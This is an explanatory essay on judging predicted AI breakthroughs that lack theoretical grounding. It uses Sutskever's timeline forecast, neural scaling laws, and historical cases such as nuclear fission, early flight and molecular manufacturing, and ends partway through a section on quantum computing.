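# Judging predicted AI breakthroughs that have no theory behind them, and the record of promised technologies

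## What a prediction of a breakthrough claims

People who build, fund and study artificial intelligence (AI) often predict a large advance within a stated number of years. Some of these advances would need only more of what engineers already do, but others would be breakthroughs, which need an idea or result that nobody has yet. Predictions of breakthroughs are hard to judge because the forecaster gives a date without being able to describe how the advance would work, and the listener has no plan to check.

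Ilya Sutskever's prediction is a good example. He co-wrote the 2012 AlexNet paper, which helped start the current wave of AI built on neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many numerical connections). He co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later left to found Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him when to expect a system that can learn as well as a human and, as a result, become superhuman. "I think like 5 to 20," Sutskever answered, and confirmed that he meant years. The interview came out on 25 November 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary posted the same day. His window therefore runs from late 2030 to late 2045.

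About a quarter of an hour earlier, Sutskever had said that "we don't know how to build" such systems, and that what companies were doing would "go some distance and then peter out". Before that, Patel had asked how training would have to change for a machine to learn the way people do, and Sutskever had replied that he had many opinions on this but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. His statements are consistent. A researcher can believe that something is possible, have private ideas about how to do it, admit that nobody has made them work, and still guess at a date, but each of those positions needs its own support.

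### Four claims in one forecast

A prediction of a breakthrough can contain four claims: that the breakthrough is possible, that a given method will achieve it, that it will arrive by some date, and that it will be useful and affordable.

Suppose a family remembers a bread their grandmother used to bake, but she left no recipe. They have all eaten it, so nobody doubts it can be made. But they can't tell from memory which flour she used or how long she let the dough rise, and remembering the bread gives them no reason to expect a loaf by Christmas. If they do find the recipe, it may require two days' work and a wood-fired oven, in which case they may well keep buying bread from the shop.

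Sutskever uses people as evidence that the breakthrough is possible, much as the family uses the bread. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each turn of the wheel. Evolution might explain that, since our ancestors needed sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years and we may have inherited a lot of preparation for both. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He infers that people have a better general way of learning than today's AI models have, and he calls this "a proof that it can be done". One could object that mathematics may draw on older faculties, such as a sense of space. Sutskever himself adds that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make the job harder. That would barely weaken the first claim, because a brain would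 still be a physical thing that learns this way. But it could seriously weaken the fourth, because a machine that needed far more computing than expected might cost too much to run.

Sutskever sometimes makes only the first claim. *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes him as saying, without giving a date, that a day will come when AI does everything people can do.

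Sutskever says much less about method in the interview. He says that a lot depends on reliable generalisation, a learner's ability to apply what it learned in one situation to others, and that today's models are dramatically worse at this than people. He also discusses value functions, which estimate partway through a task whether it is going well. A chess player who has just lost a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong without playing to the end. But he says that a value function only makes learning more efficient, and that a system could get to the same place more slowly without one. He does not disclose the principle that he thinks is missing.

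Sutskever may well have found something. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested in SSI after a rare look at its secret research, and Sutskever said that the company had work "worthy of scaling up". SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) noted that SSI had not yet released a notable model or research paper. A month later Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that an investor said a first model was days away. It also reported that outside experts believed the model would keep adjusting its own connections as it read, whereas existing models stay fixed after training. None of this lets an outsider check the method, and Nvidia has an interest in SSI's success because it supplies the chips SSI will use.

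Even a finished product would not make the method clear right away. Patel suggested that once one company released a human-like learner, its rivals would see how to build one. Sutskever thought they would learn only that something different was possible, and would then have to work out how to do it.

He gave no reasons for the figure of 5 to 20 years, and elsewhere in the conversation he allowed that the wait might be long. The argument from human learning can't justify that figure. People learned just as well in 1950, so the argument would have been equally good then, and anyone who had used it to predict a breakthrough in 5 to 20 years would have been wrong.

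When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer "will reveal itself". He thought rapid economic growth was likely once such systems were widely used, but found its speed hard to predict. The interview also opens with a puzzle that should worry anyone who infers usefulness from ability. The models of late 2025 did very well on hard tests, but Sutskever said their economic impact seemed dramatically behind.

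The claims depend on one another in one direction. Predicting that a technology will arrive by 2045 implies that it is possible and that somebody will find a method, though not which one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 95% chance that machines can learn as people do, a 50% chance that someone finds out how by 2045 if they can, and a 60% chance that the result is affordable if someone does. The chance of all three is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 29%. Making the first claim certain would raise this only to 30%, so with numbers like these, even conclusive proof from human brains that such learning is possible would add little to the overall forecast.

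### Extending a method or finding a new one

Whether a forecast involves a breakthrough at all depends on what the forecaster thinks is missing. Today's leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text. In the main early stage, which engineers call pre-training, the network learns to predict the next piece of text. Scaling means giving the same recipe more computing power, more data and a bigger network. In pre-training the gains from scaling followed a power law, a relation that Patel likened to a law of physics. In its simplest form it reads

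L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the model's prediction error, C is the computing power, and a and b are constants that researchers measure. Each tenfold increase in C then multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^(−b). If b were 0.05, ten times the computing would leave 89% of the error.

Sutskever says companies love scaling because they know they will get something for their money, which makes it a very low-risk investment. Research offers no such assurance, and a manager can only tell researchers to go and come up with something. He calls the years from roughly 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks a second age of research is now beginning, with much bigger computers, because the supply of training text is finite and he does not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

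A person who expects scaling to suffice is predicting that a measured curve will continue and that lower error will turn into the abilities people want. Anyone can check both predictions as models get bigger, and the cost of the next step can be estimated. A person who expects new ideas to be necessary is predicting a discovery, and continued progress along the curve is no sign that the discovery is near. If the next, much larger model disappoints, that counts against the first forecast but doesn't affect the second, even if both name the same year.

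AI researchers use "paradigm" to mean a basic approach to building AI that later work refines. Deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) is one, and the LLM is another. In an earlier interview with Patel, while he was still at OpenAI, Sutskever said that the paradigm of the day would go very far but was quite likely not the form artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take, meaning, roughly, an AI able to do all the intellectual work people do. He hesitated to say what the next paradigm would be. Afifi-Sabet reports that other scientists remain divided over whether today's neural networks can lead to AGI or whether it needs a new architecture.

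In practice, extending and discovering are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, changed the recipe, and companies then scaled that up too. Sutskever himself finds it ambiguous whether a more productive way of using the same computers counts as scaling. New ideas also have to be shown to work at large scale. Sutskever argues that a good idea does not need the largest computers, since AlexNet used two graphics processors and no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind LLMs, used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer convinced researchers only as it kept working with more and more computing power, and Sutskever agreed.

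Some forecasts mix the two kinds. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the expectation that AI will take over AI research and then quickly produce much more capable AI. Someone who holds this view can say that people need only extend existing methods until AI can find whatever ideas are still missing. That is still a prediction of a breakthrough, but one made by AI rather than by people.

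### What the date is a date for

A timeline is a forecast of when a technology will arrive, given as a single date or as probabilities spread over many dates. Mowshowitz lists half a dozen events that an AI timeline may forecast, including the arrival of an AI with particular abilities, an effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These events could be years apart.

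AGI is also hard to define. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* distinguishes it from superintelligence, which would surpass people across a broad range of tasks, and says that neither has an agreed threshold. The headline comes from Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, who thought in October 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on that moment as when AGI was created. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term". Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports both remarks.

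Sutskever expects a different kind of system within 5 to 20 years, more like a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old who knows little but could learn any job. He thinks that the term AGI caught on as a reaction to "narrow" AI such as chess programs, and that a human being would not meet its standard, since people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn as they go. Even if Brockman is right about Astra, that would not settle whether the learner Sutskever describes has arrived.

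"5 to 20" is also vague because he attached no probability to it. If he meant a range that he was 80% sure of, he should expect such ranges to miss one time in five. If he meant only a rough sense of scale, it is hard to say what would count as a miss. Even a careful timeline is less certain than people take it to be. When a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated (events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time), half of events still come later than the forecaster's median date. Mowshowitz makes this point in *AI #194*, where he warns readers not to treat predictions as assurances.

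A forecaster who cannot examine the method can still look at past cases. The cases chosen for comparison are the reference class, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred among them. If ten families tried to reconstruct a lost recipe and three succeeded within a year, the base rate for success within a year is 30%. Choosing the class is harder than calculating the rate. Human-like machine learning might belong with technologies that had a working example in nature, as aircraft had in birds, or with long-promised engineering projects such as fusion power. These two classes may have different base rates.

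### Deciding before anyone knows

People are already acting on these forecasts. By July 2026 SSI had raised more than $7 billion and was valued at $32 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. Its investors need all four claims to be true, including the one about money that Sutskever left open. The second claim matters more to a company that buys processors to run ever larger LLMs. Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* suggested that if SSI's approach works, models will become more efficient and size will matter less, so the AI giants might need fewer chips. The date matters most to SSI's own strategy. Sutskever leaned towards going straight to superintelligence without selling products first, and said that long timelines were one reason he might change the plan.

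Public policy faces the same problem with higher stakes. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecasters Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo debated the chance that an explosive acceleration of AI progress yields AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%. They agreed that the gap was not very large and that society needs a sensible plan at either figure. Mowshowitz asks that such a plan not rely on the crucial events coming after 2027, but still work if they do.

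This advice is sensible for anyone who accepts that a reasonable estimate can't be much lower than 20%. It will not persuade someone who suspects that nobody has grounds for any such number, and who would first want to know what grounds there could be.

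## What counts as theoretical grounding, and whether success requires it

A forecaster can have good reasons to expect a breakthrough without knowing how anyone will achieve it. The strongest reason is theoretical grounding, which is accepted knowledge that shows a technology is possible and what conditions it must meet. The weakest is a hunch that an expert can't explain. Most predictions about AI rest on something in between.

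### Five kinds of support

Accepted laws give the strongest support when they yield a number that a design has to reach. An engineer who knows the weight of a lorry and the strength of steel can calculate, before anyone builds the bridge, how thick a beam must be. In fusion research, the Lawson criterion provides such a number, a threshold that combines the fuel's temperature, density and confinement time.

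A working small-scale demonstration comes next. It shows that something can be done and how to do it, but only at that scale. Doubling every length in a model aeroplane makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so a design that flies as a model may not fly at full size.

An empirical regularity is a measured trend that has held reliably but that nobody has derived from an accepted theory. A farmer who has recorded for years how much grain each extra bag of fertiliser adds can forecast the next harvest without knowing any chemistry. The forecast becomes risky if she uses ten times as many bags as she ever has.

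An existence proof is a working example, natural or artificial, that shows something is possible without showing how to build it. Birds were an existence proof for heavier-than-air flight.

Expert intuition is the weakest of the five. If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* recounts how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi whether nuclear chain reactions were a serious prospect. Fermi replied "Nuts!", and when pressed, explained that he meant a remote possibility, about 10%. Fermi had a chain reaction running in Chicago by December 1942. His estimate wasn't necessarily a mistake, since unlikely things happen, but nobody else could check how he reached it. The forum post *Futurism's Track Record* suggests that past futurists judged feasibility much better than timing, though this is an impression from reading old predictions, not the result of a survey.

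The ranking changes with the claim that the forecaster wants to support.

| Kind of support | Possibility | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws that give a numerical condition | Strong, if someone has measured the inputs | Fixes what any method must achieve | Little |
| Small-scale demonstration | Strong at that scale | Strong | Some, if only ordinary engineering remains |
| Empirical regularity | Strong near the measured range | Favours continuing the current method | Good while the trend lasts |
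| Existence proof | Strong for what the existing case does | A hint at most | None |
| Expert intuition | Moderate | Weak | Weak |

Someone watching a gull in 1900 had better evidence that flight was possible than any trend could provide, but no evidence about what year people would build a working airplane.

### Nuclear fission

At a British Association meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed a quarter-century of work on turning one element into another. According to *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), he warned people who hoped to get power from such reactions that their expectations were "the merest moonshine". He knew that nuclei held a great deal of energy, and the same report mentions that mass and energy are convertible. But physicists had to fire particles at nuclei one by one and had no self-sustaining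 reaction. In another version, the remark applies only to the means and knowledge of the day, and on that reading he was right.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, was crossing a street and thinking about Rutherford's remark when, by his own account, he saw a way around it. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, one reaction would cause two, two would cause four, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about 10^24 reactions, roughly one for every atom in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard had a numerical condition, that each reaction must cause more than one other, but he knew of no element that met it. His 1934 patent application describes a heat exchanger and a turbine for a reactor with no known fuel. One of his examples needed particles made of two neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed, and another used a beryllium reaction that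 would have absorbed energy instead of releasing it. Given these gaps and errors, a physicist who read the application in 1934 could reasonably have put it aside.

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann supplied the missing fact in December 1938, when they found in Berlin that uranium struck by neutrons produced much lighter elements. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus had split. Fifteen months later, Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, proposed a bomb that used nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons. They estimated that the number of neutrons would grow by a factor of 2.7 every four billionths of a second, so 80 doublings would take less than a quarter of a millionth of a second. Ordinary uranium would not work because 99.3% of it is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons. Slowing the neutrons with water would not work either,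 because the reaction would grow so slowly that the metal would burst apart after releasing about as much energy as ordinary explosives.

Neutrons escape through the surface of a lump of uranium, and a small lump has a lot of surface for its volume. A bomb therefore needs a minimum size, at which fission produces neutrons as fast as they leak out. The calculation takes three steps:

λ = 1 / (n × σ)

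r = 0.8 × λ

M = (4/3) × π × r³ × ρ

Here n is the number of atoms per cubic centimetre, and σ is the cross-section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron. λ is the average distance a neutron travels before hitting a nucleus, r is the critical radius, ρ is the density and M is the critical mass. With a cross-section of 10^(−23) square centimetres and a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, λ is 2.6 centimetres, r is 2.1 centimetres and M is about 600 grams.

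The accepted critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235, with no casing to reflect neutrons back, is about 50 kilograms. Frisch and Peierls's estimate was too low by a factor of about 80. They had no measurement of the cross-section for fast neutrons and argued on theoretical grounds that almost every collision would cause fission. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, traces the underestimate to that conjectured cross-section, which was far too high. Mass depends on the cube of the radius, so a radius about four times too small accounts for most of the gap.

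The error mattered in practice. They estimated that 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, producing a critical mass would take six days if it were 600 grams, but 500 days if it were 50 kilograms. They also thought that only thermal diffusion, which uses a temperature difference to separate light atoms from heavy ones, could produce the amounts needed, but the Manhattan Project relied mainly on other methods. They gave no date, but they were right that a bomb was possible and about what kind it would be.

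They were also somewhat lucky, because a prediction based on accepted laws can still fail if the numbers put into it are wrong. If the real cross-sections had been ten times smaller, the critical mass would have been a thousand times larger, or about 50 tonnes, and no aircraft could have carried it.

### Engines and aeroplanes before their theories

Thomas Newcomen had no theory of heat, but his steam engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712. In 1824 Sadi Carnot published the first analysis of how much work heat can do, and physicists stated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Newcomen could draw on some science, since experimenters had shown in the previous century that the atmosphere exerts pressure. His engine condensed steam under a piston so that the air pushed the piston down.

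The theory later became useful for judging how far engines could improve. Carnot's reasoning leads to a maximum efficiency of 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, that is 1 − 293/373, or 21%. Newcomen's engines turned about 1% of their heat into work, so an owner who knew the limit would have seen how much improvement was still possible.

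The Wright brothers also worked from measurements. Their first gliders lifted much less than they expected from a standard formula:

lift = k × S × V² × C

S is the wing's area, V is the speed of the air, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant that engineers had long taken to be 0.005 in the units of the day. In late 1901 the brothers built a wind tunnel and measured about 200 small wing shapes. They also concluded that k was nearer 0.0033, so the old value overstated the lift by about half. They did not need to know why a curved wing lifts, and most of the mathematical theory engineers now use came after the brothers flew.

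Birds helped the Wright brothers work out how to balance an aircraft. According to Time, the brothers watched buzzards and agreed that the birds kept their balance by changing the angle of their wings, and by 1899 they were building kites with movable wingtips. But birds did not show them what engine to use, and aeroplanes don't fly by flapping their wings.

Wilbur Wright probably knew as much about flight as anyone alive, and he got the date badly wrong. In a 1908 speech reproduced by Great Aviation Quotes, he admitted he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. Time reports that he said "a thousand years", shortly after he had tested a glider. Orville Wright's *The Beginning of Human Flight* (1916) records four flights on 17 December 1903, the first lasting twelve seconds and the last fifty-nine. Wilbur had made his forecast before the wind-tunnel tests, when his best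 evidence was a disappointing glider and a formula with a wrong constant.

A technology can succeed without theoretical grounding, but the lack of a theory may still be a warning. People remember engines and aeroplanes partly because they worked. Alchemists also experimented for centuries without an accepted theory, and they never turned lead into gold. Once physicists understood the nucleus, they could explain why heating and mixing would never have done it.

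### Molecular manufacturing

Calculations from physics don't guarantee success either. In the 1980s the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing, in which machines the size of large molecules, which he called assemblers, would build objects by holding other molecules in exactly the right position to react. In his 1992 technical book *Nanosystems*, he calculated how fast and how accurately such machinery could work even though heat constantly jostles atoms. He also had an existence proof, because the ribosomes in living cells build proteins by joining small molecules in a specified order.

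Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon shaped like a football, thought the idea was impossible. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes his objection of September 2001 that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". Smalley's reasoning was that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms at once. An assembler would need a finger to control each of them, there would be no room for so many fingers, and the atoms would stick to them anyway. In an open letter of April 2003 Drexler answered that his assemblers neither had nor needed such fingers, any more than enzymes do. (Enzymes are the molecules that speed up reactions in cells.)

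*Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced the full exchange between Smalley and Drexler in a chemists' magazine. Smalley argued that a machine that worked like an enzyme could make only the sort of thing that life already makes, because enzymes work in water and living things don't make steel or silicon chips. Drexler replied that he was not proposing to copy biology. His machines would use mechanical arms to bring reactive molecules together, without relying on water to carry them.

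The Foresight Institute suggests that Smalley wanted to protect research funding from public fears about nanotechnology, but that motive would have no bearing on whether he was right about the chemistry. Kurzweil (2003) sided with Drexler in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, published the same day as the exchange, and predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide effective tools against poverty, pollution and disease. The decade isn't over, but as of October 2026 nobody has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler.

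No one has built Drexler's assembler. Smalley may have been right that it can't work, though Drexler's supporters could say that hardly anyone has paid for a serious attempt. Even if all of Drexler's calculations were correct, they described how a finished assembler would behave without giving chemists a practical way to make the first one with the tools they had. Frisch and Peierls could at least point to existing methods for separating isotopes. Chemists also didn't generally accept Drexler's account of the reactions, so his theory fell short of full theoretical grounding, and the case is only a partial test of whether such grounding is enough.

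### Neural scaling laws

LLM developers are in some ways closer to Newcomen than to Frisch and Peierls, because they have careful measurements but no accepted theory that explains them. The best-known measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging in size from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

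Their measure of error was the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A loss of 3.0 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−3.0), or about 5%. The loss followed the power law given earlier, L = a × C^(−b), with b measured at 0.050 when the computing was used in the best way.

Ten times the computing therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. A loss of 3.0 would become 2.67, and the typical probability would rise from 5% to 7%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the computing.

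This formula can't hold forever, because it lets the loss fall towards zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced a model called Chinchilla, used a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that, with the best choice of N and D for a given amount of computing C, the loss above E shrinks as C^(−1/6). Ten times as much computing would then reduce the loss above E by about 32%.

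The two formulas can give similar predictions for small increases in computing and diverge for larger ones. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 and the floor is 1.7, roughly where Kaplan and colleagues guessed it might be. With ten times the computing, the formula without a floor gives 2.67 and the formula with a floor gives 2.59. With a million times the computing, they give 1.50 and 1.83, and the 1.50 is impossible because it is below the floor. Kaplan and colleagues noticed a similar contradiction in their own results. They concluded that their laws must break down at or before about a trillion parameters, though they thought this number could be off by a factor of ten either way.

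One of their practical conclusions failed sooner. They advised developers to use most of their extra computing on bigger models, so that with ten times the computing, a developer would train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla researchers fitted their formula to more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow at nearly the same rate, with about 20 tokens for every parameter. Earlier flagship models such as GPT-3 had only one or two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the mistake to the 2020 rule's extrapolation from the early part of unfinished training runs. The power law still held, but companies had trained very large models on too little text.

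*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing widened between the models used to fit it and the models it had to predict. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. These are reasons to trust a scaling law more for the next model than for one several jumps in size later.

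### Attempts to explain the scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them. They compared their results to thermodynamics and hoped that someone would find the underlying "statistical mechanics", an account of the small-scale behaviour that produces the large-scale rules. Several researchers have since tried to develop such an account.

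Most explanations start from the data. If some facts and skills appear often in text and many others appear rarely, and a model learns the common ones first, its progress will slow in a regular way as it moves on to the rarer ones. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a scaling law from Zipf's law, the observation that a few words are very common and most are rare. But the derivation does not yield the exponents that engineers measure.

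Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do calculate exponents, for the case in which the amount of text is what holds the model back. Words that are far apart in a text depend on each other only weakly, and the strength of the dependence falls with distance n as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, random noise of about the size P^(−1/2) hides any weaker pattern. A model can therefore learn only from patterns up to a distance at which signal and noise are equal, and this distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). Meanwhile, longer usable context makes the next word easier to predict, and the uncertainty above the floor falls as n^(−γ). Putting the two together gives

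L − floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

They measured β and γ for two collections of text. For TinyStories, a set of simple computer-written stories, they found values of 0.88 and 0.325, which give an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. Ten times as much text should then remove about 35% of the loss above the floor for TinyStories and 28% for Wikipedia. The models they trained matched these predictions within the margin of error, without any adjustment to make them fit. The result is impressive, but the models were learning from only a few tens of tokens of context, and they ask whether the theory still holds for industrial models that use trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 or more.

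Liu and Gore disagree that the exponents come from the details of the data. They attribute them to general features of the network, such as the step that turns its outputs into probabilities, and predict an exponent of 1/3 for the amount of data, regardless of the text. They cite two fits to the Chinchilla results, which gave 0.28 and 0.37. The theories aren't in direct conflict, since Liu and Gore are considering models that read each text once and are not short of data. But the theories differ on whether better data could make the curve steeper or only lower it, which matters to anyone buying computers. Liu and Gore call their view a hypothesis that needs more checking and describe the laws as still largely empirical.

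*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) contrasts scaling laws with physical laws, which centuries of precise experiments support, and warns that even the power-law form might be an artefact of how researchers fit their curves. As of 2026, the scaling laws remain an empirical regularity, with some promising explanations that nobody has confirmed at full scale.

### From lower loss to a named ability

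Even a complete theory of the loss would not predict when a model will be able to do a particular job. The loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and most tokens have nothing to do with any given skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard sum, and a model goes from giving the right answer a 1% probability to giving it 99%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.01, but the average falls by less than 0.0005, which is too little to notice on the loss curve even though the model has learned arithmetic.

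On long tasks, a steady improvement in single steps can look like a sudden new ability. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Someone who was watching only the success rate on the whole task would have had little warning.

Kaplan and colleagues saw this problem in 2020 and compared the loss to the growth of an economy, which is smooth overall but can't be used to identify the technologies behind it. To forecast an ability, a researcher must also measure how success at that particular task varies with the loss or the computing, which is impossible until models sometimes succeed.

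The psychologist Gary Marcus (2025) makes a broader objection in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. He argues that predicting words is not the same as deep comprehension, and that scaling laws are "mere observations that might not hold forever", like Moore's law for computer chips. He quotes Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, saying much the same about the laws. Marcus also concluded in February 2025 that scaling alone had failed. Models have since improved a great deal, partly through training methods other than plain pre-training, so that verdict now looks too sweeping as a judgement on the industry's prospects. His point that the loss measures word prediction, not deep comprehension, still stands.

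### The brain as an existence proof

Nobody can calculate a critical mass for AGI, because accepted theory doesn't specify a loss or an amount of computing at which a machine will reach it. People who are confident that AGI is possible usually cite the human brain as evidence instead, as Sutskever does.

The argument is that brains do this work, and they are physical objects that obey the same laws as everything else. Evolution produced them without understanding anything. So some arrangement of matter can do the work, and nothing in physics stops people from building one. Further, if a computer can simulate the laws that govern a brain, then a big enough computer could in principle do whatever the brain does by simulating it in enough detail.

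A few thinkers reject that further step. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, has long argued that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. Most AI researchers are unconvinced, but even if Penrose is right, some other kind of machine might use the same processes.

The more serious objection, which Smalley made about enzymes, is that an existence proof covers only what the existing case does. A brain shows that living tissue can learn this way after hundreds of millions of years of evolution and a childhood spent in a body among other people. It doesn't follow that silicon chips can do it at a price anyone would pay, since a detailed simulation might need far more computing than the world has. Brain tissue does the job on about 20 watts, but nobody knows how much computing a machine of a different design would need to match it.

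The brain argument was as good in the 1950s as it is now, but it persuaded few people by itself. *Futurism's Track Record* suggests that in 1955 very few leading intellectuals apart from Alan Turing, John von Neumann and I. J. Good thought AGI was feasible, and that many more did by 1980, after progress in computing, AI and neuroscience. If that impression is right, they changed their minds because they saw machines do some of the work.

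The argument establishes possibility about as well as birds did for flight, unless Penrose is right about computers. It supports any particular method much less strongly. If anything, it favours the undiscovered way of learning that Sutskever infers from it over the method companies are now scaling up.

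## How to tell a supported breakthrough from a placeholder promise

A placeholder promise is a predicted breakthrough that names what is missing but gives no mechanism for supplying it. Suppose an airline executive predicts that much better batteries will let electric airliners cross the Atlantic by 2040. Her prediction is a placeholder promise if she can't say what the batteries would contain or how they would store more energy.

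The label applies to a prediction at the time someone makes it. If a chemist later finds a reaction that could store enough energy for the flight, the executive can repeat her prediction with a mechanism behind it. The new prediction may still fail, because the battery may catch fire or wear out after ten flights. Her original prediction could come true if somebody happens to invent the battery in time, but she gave her listeners no way to judge how likely that was.

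### Five questions

Three existing schemes help to separate the two kinds of prediction, although nobody designed them for exactly this purpose. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, sort predictions by what they claim and by their support, which may be a causal model, a trend, past cases, a philosophical argument or someone's judgement. They also distinguish "grind", work that effort and money will reliably complete, from "insight", which needs an unexpected idea. Project managers often estimate grind well, but the three researchers ask how anyone would predict when mathematicians will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture unproven since the nineteenth century.

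The American defence research agency DARPA screens proposals with the *Heilmeier Catechism*, eight questions by George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977. They include questions about cost, risk and who would benefit. NASA rates technologies from 1 to 9 using its *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*. Level 1 means that researchers have observed and reported the basic principles, and level 9 means that the finished system has worked on a real mission.

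Together with an old criticism of AI research, these schemes suggest five questions:

1. Does the forecaster state a mechanism? DARPA asks applicants what is new in their approach and why they think it will succeed.
2. Is there a measurable condition for success? DARPA wants mid-term and final "exams". Armstrong and colleagues mention an author who predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, which leaves readers to work out what would count as one.
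3. Do researchers have intermediate results that could have gone the other way? To complete level 3, NASA expects a team to document results that validate its predictions of key parameters.
4. Does the progress so far lie on the path to the goal?
5. Would anything make the forecaster withdraw the prediction? Armstrong and colleagues count a statement as a prediction only if events could prove it false.

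The question about the path comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began attacking the claims of AI researchers in 1965. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the first-step fallacy, a term Dreyfus took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the assumption that every improvement in a program, however small, is a step along a single line to true AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to believing that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards a moon landing.

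A monkey climbing a tree does get a few metres closer to the Moon, so a rising measurement alone doesn't show that a goal is within reach. To judge that, one has to know which obstacles remain and whether the latest improvement reduced them. A taller tree does nothing about the lack of air in space. The Wright brothers' twelve-second flight, by contrast, was a real first step because their machine already had lift, steering and power.

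Dreyfus had no background in AI, yet Armstrong and colleagues call his early criticisms "astoundingly prescient". He expected the optimism of 1965 to fade, and it did. But he also claimed that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language, and LLMs now deal with most of it.

A plan can do well on most of these questions and still be badly wrong. In 1955 four researchers proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. They were among the best-qualified people in the world, and they broke the problem into parts and offered simple models of some of them. Armstrong and colleagues think a fair observer would have rated this the most reliable AI forecast of its day. The organisers had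 described a few pieces of human thinking precisely and assumed the rest would follow, which is the first-step fallacy. But nobody in 1955 had solid grounds for saying that understanding English would be so much harder for a computer than the difficult mathematics it could already do.

### A large quantum computer

Quantum computing does much better on most of the five questions. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and it could solve some problems in chemistry and code-breaking far faster than an ordinary computer. But qubits are fragile. According to *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI, 2024), the best operations on pairs of qubits succeeded about 99.9% of the time, but many applications need fewer than one error in 10 billion.

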